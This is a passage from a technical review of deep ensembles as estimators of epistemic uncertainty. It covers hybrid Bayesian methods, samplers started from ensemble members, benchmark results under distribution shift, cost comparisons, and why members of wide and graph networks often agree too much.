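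Wilson and Izmailov proposed a version called MultiSWAG, which applies SWAG to each ensemble member. SWAG continues training the member at a constant learning rate and fits a Gaussian to the weights that the member passes through. Mixtures of Laplace approximations usually treat only the last layer as uncertain, which reduces the computation.

Balabanov and colleagues instead used dropout in every member, in training and at prediction time, with one random draw per member. They compared this stochastic ensemble with a plain ensemble and with MultiSWA, each with 50 members. MultiSWA averages the weights along each member's training path without fitting a Gaussian around the average.

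| Ensemble | Agreement, CIFAR-10 (%) | Total variation, CIFAR-10 | Agreement, CIFAR-100 (%) | Accuracy, CIFAR-100 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 92.5 | 0.100 | 71.4 | 62.8 |
| MultiSWA | 92.3 | 0.116 | 70.3 | 61.9 |
| With dropout | 94.1 | 0.080 | 77.2 | 68.5 |
| Reference | 100 | 0 | 100 | 67.4 |

The dropout ensemble was the closest to the reference on both datasets. However, Balabanov and colleagues tuned the dropout rate to match the reference, which is impossible for a user who doesn't have one. Dropout also prevents overfitting, and the jump in accuracy on CIFAR-100 suggests that part of the improvement came from better ensemble members. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, the dropout ensemble was again closer to the posterior than the plain ensemble (83.1% agreement compared with 79.8%), but it was less accurate (76.3% compared with 78.5%).

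### Large plain ensembles against hybrids

Jordahn, Jensen and colleagues (2025), in *On Local Posterior Structure in Deep Ensembles*, tested whether modelling the uncertainty around each member still helps as the ensemble grows. They trained 30 networks for each of several dataset and architecture combinations, covering images, short texts and molecules, and combined the networks into ensembles of up to 20. The table gives the average rank of each of the five methods by test log-likelihood, where 1 is best. SWA uses only the averaged weights from SWAG, and the "flow" method reshapes the Laplace Gaussian to fit the posterior better.

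| Method | 1 member | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 4.6 | 4.1 | 2.7 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| SWA | 3.5 | 2.9 | 2.6 | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| SWAG | 1.4 | 1.7 | 2.4 | 2.9 | 3.1 |
| Last-layer Laplace | 3.1 | 3.1 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.4 |
| Last-layer Laplace with flow | 2.4 | 3.2 | 3.8 | 3.7 | 3.6 |

For a single network, every Bayesian method helped on average. The plain ensemble ranked first once it had ten or more members. The main exception was the molecular data, where some hybrids were still slightly better with 20 members. Even there, SWA alone did better than SWAG. The gain therefore came from moving the members to averaged weights, and the Gaussian around those weights made the predictions worse.

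Jordahn and colleagues found that their results hardly changed beyond 200 samples from the mixture, so sampling error does not explain them. Fitting the members' weights to validation data did not help, because the fitted weights were almost exactly equal. This supports Wilson and Izmailov's use of equal weights for prediction, although weights chosen to predict well can differ from posterior probabilities.

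Jordahn and colleagues found that shrinking the distributions around the members improved the log-likelihood in nearly every case they tried on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The distributions were therefore too wide for use in an ensemble, as the double counting in the two-weight model would suggest. They suggest this may be because they tuned each member to predict well alone, and averaging well-calibrated members can produce an underconfident ensemble. They also note that the approximations were crude, since SWAG assumes a Gaussian and the Laplace methods cover only the last layer. The experiment is therefore evidence against these hybrids, but weaker evidence about the value of accurate uncertainty within a mode.

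The hybrids kept a small advantage in detecting unfamiliar inputs even in large ensembles, but they made worse predictions on familiar data. They can also need far more memory. A SWAG Gaussian of rank 100 stores about 100 vectors, each the length of the network's weight vector, so 20 such members need about as much memory as 2,000 ordinary networks. Jordahn and colleagues recommend a method such as last-layer Laplace when memory allows only a few members, and a plain ensemble otherwise.

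Results from Sharma and colleagues also suggest that treating more weights as uncertain is not always better. They applied variational inference to different parts of a large CIFAR-10 classifier. An ordinary network had a negative log-likelihood of 0.187. Treating all weights as uncertain worsened it to 0.214, while treating only the last block and output layer as uncertain improved it to 0.168. A Laplace approximation covering only the input and output layers did slightly better than one covering the whole network, with 900 times fewer uncertain weights.

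### Sampling from ensemble members

Another way to include the uncertainty around each member is to start a sampler from that member. In *Microcanonical Langevin Ensembles*, Sommer, Nozadze and colleagues (2025) train an ordinary ensemble and run one chain from each member. Starting from trained networks keeps the chains from getting stuck in regions of low probability. The sampler moves through the space of weights at constant speed, and the gradient and added noise change only its direction. It has no acceptance step and relies on small steps to limit the error.

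Each chain runs for 50,000 steps of burn-in and tuning, then for 10,000 more, from which 100 or 1,000 samples are kept. Each step takes two gradient evaluations, so a chain uses 120,000 however many samples are kept. An otherwise similar ensemble based on a self-tuning form of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo needed around a million.

On six small regression datasets, sampling improved on the plain ensemble in both log-likelihood and average error. Sommer and colleagues put the total running time at about twice that of the ensemble alone, but by their timings it was between two and five times as long. On the largest dataset, training the ensemble took 12 minutes and sampling took another 20, while sampling with the Hamiltonian version took 153. Prediction also takes more computation, because 100 samples per chain require 100 times as many network evaluations.

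Part of the improvement may have come from a better fit. On data on building energy use, the root mean squared error fell from 0.120 to 0.034, which suggests the starting networks were still far from the best solution. The comparison does not show what longer training or more members would have achieved with the same amount of computation. Most gains were smaller on classification tasks, which used networks of up to about 106,000 weights. For example, accuracy on one set of clothing images rose from 91.8% to 92.5%.

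These chains need the gradient over the full dataset at every step, which rules out large problems. In *Can Microcanonical Langevin Dynamics Leverage Mini-Batch Gradient Noise?*, Sommer, Diao and colleagues (2026) adapt the sampler to small batches and replace the added noise with the noise from the batches. They prove that, in the limit of small steps, this leaves the target distribution unchanged if the noise is equally strong in all directions. Real batch noise is stronger in some directions than others, so they rescale each weight by a running estimate of its gradient noise. They also make the sampler reject steps with unusually large energy errors, because it failed badly on large networks without this check.

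The rescaling reduces the bias but does not remove it. On a ten-dimensional Gaussian with unequal noise, a standardised measure of bias fell from 0.245 to 0.038, compared with 0.0001 for the full-data sampler. On three regression datasets, the new sampler nearly matched the full-data version on two and did worse on the third, with both making the same number of passes through the data.

The table compares it with a plain ensemble and an established stochastic-gradient sampler with cyclical step sizes. The ResNet has 11.2 million weights and the vision transformer has 22 million. Log predictive density is the average log probability given to the correct class, so higher is better.

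| Method | ResNet, CIFAR-10: accuracy (%) | Log predictive density | Transformer, Imagenette: accuracy (%) | Log predictive density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain ensemble | 90.0 | −0.303 | 76.9 | −0.986 |
| Cyclical sampler | 91.4 | −0.258 | 76.4 | −0.782 |
| New sampler | 91.4 | −0.260 | 77.3 | −0.771 |

Both samplers gave better probabilities than the plain ensemble. On the ResNet the two samplers were about equal, so their advantage over the ensemble there does not depend on the new dynamics. The results do not contradict those of Jordahn and colleagues, who used simpler approximations and found their clearest differences in ensembles of ten or more.

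Sampling from ensemble members probably doesn't change which solutions the ensemble covers, since noise almost never moved a member out of its basin in the toy experiments of Wild and colleagues.

In both sampling studies, the main measure of success is how well the samplers predict test data. Sheinkman and Wade left test log-likelihood out of their comparison because a higher value doesn't necessarily mean a more accurate posterior. The results on corrupted images show how far test log-likelihood and posterior accuracy can diverge. For networks with millions of weights, we don't yet know whether these samplers bring disagreement closer to its correct value.

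## Benchmarks of accuracy, calibration and behaviour under shift

Most benchmarks score a method's predictions on test data with known labels, and few include a reference posterior. Deep ensembles became a standard baseline because they scored well on these labelled tests. But nearly all the scores depend only on the average of the members' predictions, which can be the same whether or not the members disagree, so a good score does not by itself show that their disagreement is a sound measure of epistemic uncertainty.

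### What the scores measure

Accuracy depends only on which class has the highest predicted probability. Negative log-likelihood and the Brier score, both proper scoring rules, also measure the quality of the predicted probabilities. The Brier score is the sum over classes of the squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, which is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others.

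Expected calibration error groups predictions by confidence, the probability the model assigns to the predicted class, and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy. If 1,000 predictions have a confidence of about 0.90 and 820 are correct, that group's gap is 0.08. Expected calibration error is not a proper scoring rule. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) point out in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* that a classifier that ignores its input and always reports the overall class frequencies is perfectly calibrated but gives no information about individual inputs.

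The Brier score has an exact link to disagreement. Applying Krogh and Vedelsby's identity to each class probability gives

Brier score of the average = average Brier score of the members − variance of the members' predictions, summed over classes.

When an ensemble averages its members' predicted probabilities, its Brier score equals the members' average score minus the variance of their predictions, whatever the input or label. Suppose two members give the correct one of two classes probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5. Their Brier scores are 0.02 and 0.50, which average 0.26, while the averaged prediction of 0.7 scores 0.18. The difference of 0.08 is the variance of the predictions, summed over the two classes. Any disagreement therefore makes the ensemble's score better than its average member's, even if the networks have only memorised random labels, so the improvement cannot show that the disagreement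 is epistemic.

### The 2017 results

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues measured the effect of ensemble size on ImageNet.

| Members | Top-1 error (%) | Negative log-likelihood | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22.2 | 0.959 | 0.317 |
| 2 | 20.5 | 0.867 | 0.294 |
| 5 | 19.1 | 0.809 | 0.280 |
| 10 | 18.7 | 0.789 | 0.275 |

The identity accounts for the last column. If predictions vary from seed to seed with total variance τ², the expected variance within an ensemble of M is (1 − 1/M)τ², and the Brier score should fall by that amount. The scores for one and ten members imply a τ² of about 0.047. With that value, the formula predicts scores of 0.294 for two members and 0.280 for five, which match the measured values. By the same formula, five members give 89% of the improvement that ten do, which is why small ensembles are enough for most purposes.

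For regression, the study used ten standard datasets and small networks with one hidden layer. Ensembles of five had a lower negative log-likelihood than Monte Carlo dropout on eight of the ten datasets, but a higher root-mean-square error on eight. The dropout results came from an earlier paper. The contrast was large on Energy, a dataset on energy use in buildings. The ensemble's negative log-likelihood there was 1.38, compared with 1.99 for dropout, but its root-mean-square error was 2.09, compared with 1.66. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues attribute the larger errors to training on likelihood rather than squared error. This explanation fits the problem that Seitzer and colleagues later analysed.

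The ensemble's better likelihood must have come from predicting larger variances where its errors were larger. If a model has a root-mean-square error of r and predicts a Gaussian with the same variance for every input, its negative log-likelihood is at least log r + 1.42. This bound is 1.93 for dropout, close to its actual score, and 2.16 for the ensemble, far above its actual score. The result does not show whether the learned noise variance or the disagreement between the ensemble's members was responsible.

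The study also tested classifiers on classes missing from the training data, such as letters shown to networks trained on digits. Adding ensemble members raised the entropy of the averaged prediction on letters much faster than adding dropout samples did. Dropout still made some predictions with almost complete confidence. The rise in entropy is indirect evidence that the ensemble members disagree, because averaging confident predictions produces an uncertain one only if they differ.

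### Tests under distribution shift

Two studies from 2019 did much to establish ensembles as the baseline. In one, Ovadia and colleagues compared ensembles of ten networks with a single network, Monte Carlo dropout, variational inference and versions that treat only the last layer as uncertain. They also included temperature scaling, which adjusts a single network's confidence using held-out data. The datasets contained images, newsgroup posts and 37 million records of online adverts. For CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, they altered the test images with 16 kinds of corruption at five intensities. For the adverts, they replaced a growing share of the categorical features with random values.

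Every method became less accurate and less well calibrated as the shift grew. On both image datasets, ensembles were the most accurate under shift. Their calibration error was about the same as other methods' under slight shifts and lower under large ones. Temperature scaling worked well on unshifted images, but its calibration error rose sharply with the shift. On the adverts, it gave a worse Brier score than no scaling.

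Ensembles were not the best method in every test. Dropout had a better Brier score than ensembles on the advert data once more than 60% of the categorical features were random. On handwritten digits, variational inference was the least accurate method on ordinary images but clearly the best under large shifts. However, it was hard to train on the larger problems. Ovadia and colleagues warn that the ranking of methods on digits does not predict their ranking on other data. They also tested ensembles of up to 50 networks on CIFAR-10 and found that five networks gave most of the benefit.

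In *Evaluating Scalable Bayesian Deep Learning Methods for Robust Computer Vision*, Gustafsson, Danelljan and Schön (2019) tested a shift that matters for self-driving cars by training networks only on computer-generated street scenes and testing them on real ones. One task was to estimate the distance to every point in a camera image, with sparse laser measurements as a guide, using 18,930 synthetic examples for training and 1,000 real ones for testing. The other was to label every pixel with a category such as road, car or pavement, using 2,975 synthetic images for training and 500 real ones for testing. They trained 33 networks for the first task and 26 for the second, then drew many ensembles of each size from them to see how much the results varied.

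One of their scores tests how well the predicted uncertainties rank the pixels by error. They removed the most uncertain pixels step by step and compared the remaining error with the error left under an ideal ordering. Halving every predicted variance would not change this score, so they also measured calibration. For distances, they checked whether the predicted intervals at 100 confidence levels contained the right share of true values.

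Gustafsson and colleagues found that ensembles ranked distance predictions better than dropout at every size tested. Adding members improved the calibration of the distance intervals, whereas adding dropout samples made it worse. In the labelling task, both methods improved with more networks or samples, and ensembles generally improved faster. They concede that carefully tuned dropout might match ensembles on particular tasks, but they recommend ensembles as the new default.

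The distance results come closer than most benchmarks to testing whether ensemble members disagree by the right amount. A single network's intervals include only the learned noise variance, and an ensemble adds the variance between members. Calibration improved, so widening the intervals was at least a change in the right direction. But any added variance helps when intervals are too narrow, and averaging also made the distance estimates more accurate.

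### Rescaling confidence before a comparison

Temperature scaling divides a network's outputs by a constant T before converting them to probabilities. A T above 1 moves all predictions towards equal probabilities and a T below 1 makes them more confident, while the predicted class stays the same. Users choose the T that gives the lowest negative log-likelihood on held-out data.

Averaging also lowers confidence, so some of an ensemble's measured gain over an overconfident single network can be a gain that rescaling the network's confidence with one extra parameter would also provide. Suppose every member has a confidence of 0.99 in a two-class problem, four of five members agree on each input, and the majority is right 80% of the time. A single member is then right 68% of the time, and its negative log-likelihood is 1.48. The ensemble's average confidence is 0.79, and its negative log-likelihood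 is 0.50. Rescaling the single network's confidence to 0.68 lowers its negative log-likelihood to 0.63, which reduces the ensemble's advantage from 0.98 to 0.13.

The ensemble also needs rescaling, because averaging can make it underconfident. The highest probability in an averaged prediction cannot exceed the average of the members' highest probabilities. If every ImageNet network in the 2017 study had been calibrated, with a mean confidence of 77.8% to match its accuracy, the ensemble of ten would have had a mean confidence of at most 77.8% and an accuracy of 81.3%, making it underconfident by at least 3.5 percentage points. Gustafsson and colleagues found that ensembles in the labelling task went from clearly overconfident to slightly underconfident as they grew.

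A fair comparison therefore requires fitting a separate temperature to each method's final prediction, on the same held-out data. Otherwise, the ranking depends partly on how overconfident each method's networks are. Ovadia and colleagues rescaled only the single network, which was enough to show that it was still less well calibrated than the ensemble under large shifts. This advantage of the ensemble is real, because users cannot choose the right temperature for a shift in advance.

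### Whether one larger network does as well

An ensemble of four networks has four times as many weights as each member, so some of its advantage might come from size alone. Ovadia and colleagues doubled the number of filters in their single networks and found no improvement under medium or large shifts. *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* (Abe, Buchanan and colleagues, 2022) tested the idea much more thoroughly and reached a different conclusion.

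Abe and colleagues compared an ensemble of four ResNet18 networks with one wider network, both trained on CIFAR-10. The two had nearly identical Brier scores, 0.084 on the ordinary test set and 0.210 on CIFAR-10.1, a newer set of images collected in the same way. For each image, they measured how much the ensemble and the wide network each improved on a single ResNet18. The correlation between the two improvements was 0.81 on the ordinary images and 0.76 on the newer ones. Part of this correlation is automatic, because both improvements are measured from the same baseline. However, pairs of equally accurate ensembles and pairs of equally accurate single networks share a baseline in the same way, and their correlations were about as high, so the wide network resembled the ensemble about as closely as a second ensemble would.

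Dern and colleagues cite this comparison to support their capacity interpretation. By the Brier identity, the variance at an input equals the improvement from averaging there, and the larger network brings much the same improvement.

Abe and colleagues also tested whether ensembles are "effectively robust". Across many single networks, accuracy on ordinary test images predicts accuracy on shifted ones, usually along a straight line. A method is effectively robust if it does better under shift than the line predicts. Abe and colleagues drew this line from 137 CIFAR-10 networks and 78 ImageNet networks, then added ensembles of four, which lay on the same line. The same was true for negative log-likelihood, the Brier score and a measure of calibration, and even for ensembles that combined different architectures. Ensembles therefore do better under shift because they are better models in general,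 and combining several networks gives no further benefit under shift.

The conflict with Ovadia and colleagues is smaller than it seems, because Abe and colleagues compare models that already perform equally well on ordinary data, and doubling the filters may not have made the single networks perform as well as the ensembles. Abe and colleagues acknowledge that it isn't always straightforward to train one network to match an ensemble, and they still describe ensembling as a reliable way to improve a model.

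In their third experiment, Abe and colleagues measured a prediction's uncertainty as one minus the sum of its squared probabilities. With this measure, an ensemble's uncertainty is exactly the average uncertainty of its members plus the variance between them, which measures their disagreement. As in earlier studies, the variance was higher on shifted images. But when they compared ordinary and shifted images with the same average member uncertainty, the variance was almost the same, and the differences were either a few percent at most or not statistically significant. They tested ten architectures on CIFAR-10 and three on ImageNet.

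On these datasets, disagreement between members therefore added almost no information about shift beyond the members' own uncertainty. Fort and colleagues found that members disagree more on house numbers, but they did not adjust for that uncertainty. Abe and colleagues report that with exact Bayesian inference, the posterior variance stayed higher on shifted data after a similar adjustment. They conclude that ensemble members are not true posterior samples and advise caution in using ensembles to separate the two kinds of uncertainty.

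The adjustment may remove part of the epistemic signal. A network can be unsure about an image because it has seen few like it, which makes its own uncertainty partly epistemic. Disagreement between networks could then still be epistemic, but the term for their own uncertainty would not be purely aleatoric, so the usual labels would still be wrong. The shifted images also came from the same classes as the training images, so they did not include entirely new kinds of input.

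### Forcing members apart

A change in training that increases the variance term in the Brier identity usually changes the members' average score as well, so maximising disagreement does not necessarily improve the ensemble. Suppose two members both give the correct class a probability of 0.95. Moving them to 1.00 and 0.90 leaves the average probability at 0.95, so the ensemble's score does not change. No probability can exceed 1, so any wider spread must lower that average. With accurate, confident members, more disagreement therefore means worse predictions on familiar data.

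Training methods that push members apart have had mixed results at best. D'Angelo and Fortuin's repulsion in function space lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10. Hofman and colleagues tested DARE, which makes the weights as large as the training loss allows so that members diverge away from the data. On CIFAR-10 it did worse than a plain ensemble at every task they tried, including detecting unfamiliar images, its main purpose.

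### Detecting unfamiliar images

The most recent broad comparison is the November 2026 benchmark that accompanies *probly*. It covers 23 methods and averages each result over three runs. Ensembles have ten members, and the hyperparameters generally come from the paper that introduced each method. The CIFAR-10 networks are ResNet18s trained from scratch for 200 epochs. The ImageNet networks are ResNet50s that all start from the same pretrained weights and train for another 20 epochs. The members of the ImageNet ensembles are therefore not randomly initialised and differ only through the randomness of the further training.

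The table compares selected methods on two tests. The "declining" columns show the classifier's accuracy on the images that remain after it refuses to label those with the highest total uncertainty, averaged over all refusal rates. The other columns show the probability that a random unfamiliar image gets a higher uncertainty score than a random familiar one, using epistemic scores where a method provides them. Unfamiliar images are "near" if they resemble the training classes and "far" if they don't.

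| Method | ImageNet: declining | Near | Far | CIFAR-10: declining | Near | Far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.927 | 0.777 | 0.779 | 0.993 | 0.872 | 0.912 |
| Single network, temperature scaling | 0.914 | 0.788 | 0.803 | 0.994 | 0.874 | 0.919 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.935 | 0.783 | 0.820 | 0.997 | 0.901 | 0.928 |
| Credal wrapper | 0.930 | 0.800 | 0.828 | 0.997 | 0.918 | 0.952 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.921 | 0.773 | 0.780 | 0.990 | 0.838 | 0.894 |
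| Variational inference | 0.930 | 0.748 | 0.778 | 0.982 | 0.828 | 0.835 |
| BatchEnsemble | 0.912 | 0.751 | 0.761 | 0.993 | 0.875 | 0.905 |
| Deep deterministic uncertainty | 0.928 | 0.681 | 0.798 | 0.995 | 0.899 | 0.935 |

Deep ensembles ranked first or joint first at choosing which images to decline to classify, but this score depends partly on accuracy, since a better classifier scores higher even if it declines images at random. They ranked between fourth and seventh at detecting unfamiliar images. When the unfamiliar images were similar to ImageNet's, disagreement among ten networks detected them slightly less well than a single network with temperature scaling. On CIFAR-10, where the ensemble members started from different random weights, the ensemble clearly outperformed the temperature-scaled network. This fits the view that separate initialisation matters, though the two tests also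 differ in architecture and data.

The credal wrapper uses the same ten trained networks as the deep ensemble. It forms a credal set from their predictions and scores epistemic uncertainty by the range of entropies within that set. On images close to CIFAR-10, this score raised the detection result from 0.901 to 0.918 without further training. The choice of formula therefore matters more for detection than the results for declining to predict suggested.

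A poor formula can lower results much more. Hofman and colleagues also tried a measure that averages, across members, the gap between a member's highest probability and the probability it gives to the ensemble's predicted class. This average is zero whenever all members choose the same class. With this measure, the deep ensemble's result on near CIFAR-10 images fell from 0.901 to 0.799. On the declining task, the choice of formula made almost no difference.

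Detecting unfamiliar images is a partial test of epistemic uncertainty, because the result depends only on how the scores rank the images. A method could do well even if its disagreement scores were ten times too large or too small.

### Choosing data to label

Epistemic uncertainty should show which new labels would be most useful. Hofman and colleagues tested this by starting with a small labelled set and repeatedly adding the examples with the highest uncertainty. For CIFAR-10, they started with 1,000 images and added 1,000 in each of nine rounds. They also used a dataset of handwritten letters described by numerical features and a synthetic problem with five classes. The table gives the average test accuracy over all rounds. Margin selection takes the examples whose two most likely classes have the closest probabilities.

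| Network and selection rule | Letters | Synthetic | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single network, random | 0.934 | 0.875 | 0.794 |
| Single network, margin | 0.959 | 0.890 | 0.815 |
| Deep ensemble, epistemic uncertainty | 0.960 | 0.783 | 0.843 |
| Deep ensemble, total uncertainty | 0.959 | 0.857 | 0.843 |

On CIFAR-10, the ensemble was the best method tested, mainly because averaging makes it a better classifier. Ensembles trained on randomly chosen images did about as well as a single network with margin selection. On the synthetic data, an ensemble that chose examples by disagreement did much worse than a single network trained on random examples, and choosing by total uncertainty worked better than choosing by disagreement.

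Krogh and Vedelsby had more success, but their networks learned a square wave from noiseless examples added one at a time. The *probly* benchmark adds examples in large batches, and the most uncertain ones may resemble each other. Some may also lie in unusual regions that have little effect on test accuracy. Hofman and colleagues suggest that the aleatoric part helps because it is high near the boundaries between classes. They also note that a selection rule can only be as good as the estimate it uses, so the problem may be inaccurate estimates of epistemic uncertainty rather than its use as a guide.

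### Testing the separation against known label probabilities

The clearest way to test whether an ensemble separates epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty is to compare its predictions with the true label probabilities. Most datasets give only one label per image, but some have many people label each image, and the shares of their votes approximate the true probabilities. If 12 of 15 experts choose one class, a perfect model would give that class a probability of about 0.8. Any difference between the prediction and the vote shares is the model's error, which epistemic uncertainty is meant to cover.

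Hofman and colleagues trained ten-member ensembles on three such datasets and checked whether the experts' shares lay between the lowest and highest member predictions for every class. They did for only 2.9% of microscope images of mouse bone, 23% of MRI scans and 30% of synthetic shapes. On the bone images, which have three classes, the members agreed with each other much more than with the experts. Their averaged prediction was wrong by about 0.15 per class on average, while their individual predictions spanned a range of only about 0.14.

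The coverage figures understate how well the ensembles perform. If all the experts agree, the true share is 1, and a range that ends at 0.99 counts as a failure even though it is almost right. The shares are also noisy because each bone image has about 15 votes. The networks started from a pretrained model, which may have reduced their disagreement. None of this explains the average error of 0.15, which one would expect if the members share a bias.

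The other tasks are less demanding, because a method can decline the right images or detect unfamiliar ones with a single score that mixes both kinds of uncertainty. Hofman and colleagues find that no method is best at everything, but they recommend deep ensembles to users who need one method for all three standard tasks.

### Training, memory and prediction cost

The main argument against deep ensembles is how much computation they need. In the *probly* benchmark, a single network took about 3 hours to train on ImageNet and an ensemble of ten took about 25 hours. On CIFAR-10, the single network took 30 minutes and the ensemble 5 hours. Training members in parallel reduces the waiting time but not the total computation.

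The table gives approximate costs relative to one ordinary network, using that benchmark's settings.

| Method | Training runs | Stored weights | Network evaluations per prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single network, temperature scaling | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Deep ensemble or credal wrapper | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 1 | 1 | 100 |
| Variational inference | 1 | 2 | 100 |
| BatchEnsemble | 1 | slightly over 1 | 10 |
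| Deep deterministic uncertainty | 1 | 1, plus a Gaussian for each class | 1 |

Dropout takes little computation to train, but with 100 samples it needs ten times as many evaluations per prediction as the ensemble, so over long use it could need more computation in total. Gustafsson and colleagues consider the computation needed for prediction the main drawback of both methods, because it grows in proportion to the number of networks or samples and a car has to respond in real time.

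Deep deterministic uncertainty avoids repeated evaluation by training one network with a constraint that keeps different inputs apart in its internal features, then measuring how well a new input's features fit the training data. Gillis and Trappenberg rate methods of this type among the best at detecting unfamiliar inputs. In the *probly* results, deep deterministic uncertainty matched the deep ensemble on CIFAR-10 but was among the worst methods on near ImageNet images, so a user can't assume that it will work on a new problem without testing it.

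The other obvious alternative is a larger single network. Abe and colleagues note that it often performs about as well as an ensemble with a similar total number of weights, so the choice may depend on which is easier to train and run. But the larger network gives only one prediction for each input. So does a distilled network, which Lakshminarayanan and colleagues suggest when memory is limited. Distillation trains one network to imitate the ensemble's averaged prediction, which can preserve much of the accuracy but discards the disagreement among its members.

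## Reports from large models, graph networks and scientific use

The benchmarks mostly tested ensembles of moderate-sized image classifiers, which usually start from separate random weights and disagree readily on unfamiliar images. Ensemble members often agree much more when they are wider networks, graph networks or networks that start from the same pretrained model, even where they have little data or are wrong.

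### Width as hidden averaging

Averaging alone can make models agree. *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* (Kirsch, 2024) considers several ensembles of M networks each and treats each ensemble's averaged prediction as the output of one large model. Each of these averages estimates the mean prediction over all seeds, so the disagreement between the large models goes to zero as M grows.

The individual networks still disagree. The mutual information of the whole collection splits exactly into two parts:

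$$I_{\text{all networks}}=I_{\text{between ensembles}}+\text{average } I_{\text{within ensembles}}.$$

Suppose, as in an earlier example, that half of all seeds lead to the prediction (0.9, 0.1) and the other half to (0.1, 0.9). The total disagreement between seeds is then 0.37 nats. About 0.18 nats of this remains as disagreement between ensembles if each ensemble has two members, and only 0.07 nats if each has five.

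Kirsch demonstrated the effect with networks trained on four noisy points from a sine curve, comparing ten ensembles at each size from 1 to 64 networks. The larger the ensembles were, the less their predictions differed from one another, even far from the training points. Averaging more networks added no knowledge of the curve, most of which four points leave undetermined. This fits the result of Huang and colleagues that averaging removes only the procedural part of the error.

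Kirsch also regrouped 24 CIFAR-10 classifiers into 12 pairs, 8 groups of three and so on, up to two groups of 12. As the groups grew, they disagreed less on photographs of house numbers, and detection of these photographs became slightly worse. The regrouping exaggerates the effect a little, because having fewer groups lowers the estimate of the spread. If single networks have variance τ², the expected measured variance falls from 0.96τ² for 24 single networks to 0.04τ² for two groups of 12. Averaging accounts for a factor of 12 in this drop, and the smaller number of groups accounts for a factor of about two.

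A wide layer sums over many units, much as an ensemble averages over many networks. Kirsch hypothesises that a large network is already a kind of ensemble internally, so separately trained copies agree for the same reason that large ensembles do. In a test with ensembles of ten networks trained on handwritten digits, widening the networks lowered the mutual information on both digits and pictures of clothing. Accuracy stayed about the same, and detection of the clothing pictures improved slightly. Widening therefore preserved the ranking of inputs, but the amount of disagreement depended on the width.

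Kirsch then tried to recover the hidden members by training ten masks for one wide network, each of which kept a different part of its weights. The resulting sub-networks disagreed nearly as much as separately trained networks of the same width. However, the procedure rewards masks for being different, so it could produce disagreement even if the original network did not work as an ensemble. The sub-networks' averaged prediction was also worse than the intact network's at detecting clothing.

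Kirsch took pretrained ImageNet classifiers, removed the layer that averages over image regions, and treated each region's prediction as an ensemble member. The results were mixed, and disagreement between regions may partly reflect where the object is in the image. Kirsch accepts that these experiments are consistent with implicit ensembling but do not prove it.

In the analysis by He and colleagues, the variance between infinitely wide networks does not vanish after training, because each trained function still depends on the initial one. This qualifies Kirsch's claim that all such networks converge to the same function whatever their starting weights. The variance does vanish if every network starts with an output of zero, as in the models of Dern and colleagues. How fast disagreement shrinks with width may therefore depend on the scale of the initial outputs as well as on any hidden averaging.

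### Low disagreement with little data

Small training sets can also produce low disagreement. Fellaji and Pennerath (2024), in *The Epistemic Uncertainty Hole*, trained ten ResNet18 networks on subsets of CIFAR-10 and measured their disagreement on test images as mutual information. Above about 1,000 training images, mutual information fell as the training set grew, as expected, but below that number it rose with more data. With the smallest sets, it was also about the same for correctly and incorrectly classified images, so it didn't help identify errors.

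They then varied the amount of training data and the width of networks with two hidden layers. On handwritten digits, mutual information fell as they added data, but also as they widened the networks. On CIFAR-10, it was low for wide networks trained on few images, where they had expected it to be highest. Monte Carlo dropout showed a similar pattern. When they used house numbers as unfamiliar images, the ensemble's epistemic scores were worse than random guessing at detecting them for wide networks trained on few images and for narrow networks trained on many.

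Fellaji and Pennerath expected epistemic uncertainty to fall with more data and rise with more parameters. The expectation about data is well founded. If a Bayesian model is correct, each new label makes the next one easier to predict on average while the noise stays the same, so the mutual information cannot rise on average. The expectation about parameters has no comparable basis, because suitably scaled Bayesian networks approach a Gaussian process as they become wider, and their uncertainty settles at a fixed level. The result for small datasets is therefore the more serious of the two.

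Fellaji and Pennerath leave the cause open, but the training schedule may be part of it. They trained the two-layer networks on CIFAR-10 for 200 passes through the data, whatever the size of the subset, so small subsets probably led to far fewer weight updates. Some networks may have stayed close to their initial predictions, which would make them agree. Training every network until it fits its data would test this. Whatever the cause, low mutual information is not a reliable sign that a network has enough data.

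### Graph networks

A graph network makes predictions about objects and the links between them, such as the atoms and bonds of a molecule or the points of a road network. The most common type uses message passing, which repeatedly combines the features of each object, or node, with those of its neighbours. Vieira, Ribeiro and Borovitskiy (2026) tested five-member ensembles of such networks on eight datasets in *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?*

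The table gives the negative log-likelihood for seven of them. The constant prediction is the same for every input and uses only the overall distribution of the training labels. The last column, calculated from the two columns before it, shows how much more probability the ensemble gave to the test labels than a single network did.

| Dataset | Task | Constant prediction | Single network | Ensemble | Gain in likelihood |
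|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CiteSeer | Classify nodes | 1.792 | 0.929 | 0.929 | 0% |
| Tolokers2 | Classify nodes | 0.525 | 0.371 | 0.367 | 0.4% |
| MolHIV | Classify molecules | 0.141 | 0.115 | 0.112 | 0.3% |
| Artnetviews | Predict a number per node | 1.425 | 0.993 | 0.958 | 3.6% |
| Chameleon | Predict a number per node | 1.415 | 0.868 | 0.749 | 12.6% |
| QM9, 5% of the data | Predict a number per molecule | 1.404 | 0.833 | 0.803 | 3.0% |
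| PEMS | Predict traffic speeds | 1.37 | 2.51 | 2.39 | 12.7% |

In the ImageNet results of Lakshminarayanan and colleagues, an ensemble of five networks assigned 16% more probability to the test labels than a single network did. Vieira and colleagues cite gains of about 20% in computer vision.

They also tested whether disagreement between members contributed to the gains in regression. To remove it, they kept the ensemble's averaged prediction but replaced the ensemble's variance with that of one random member, or with the average of the members' own variances. On Artnetviews and QM9, the scores hardly changed, so nearly all of the gain came from a more accurate mean. Disagreement mattered somewhat more on Chameleon, where linked nodes often have different values. Ensembling made the calibration error worse on both Chameleon (from 0.137 to 0.266) and QM9 (from 0.568 to 0.595).

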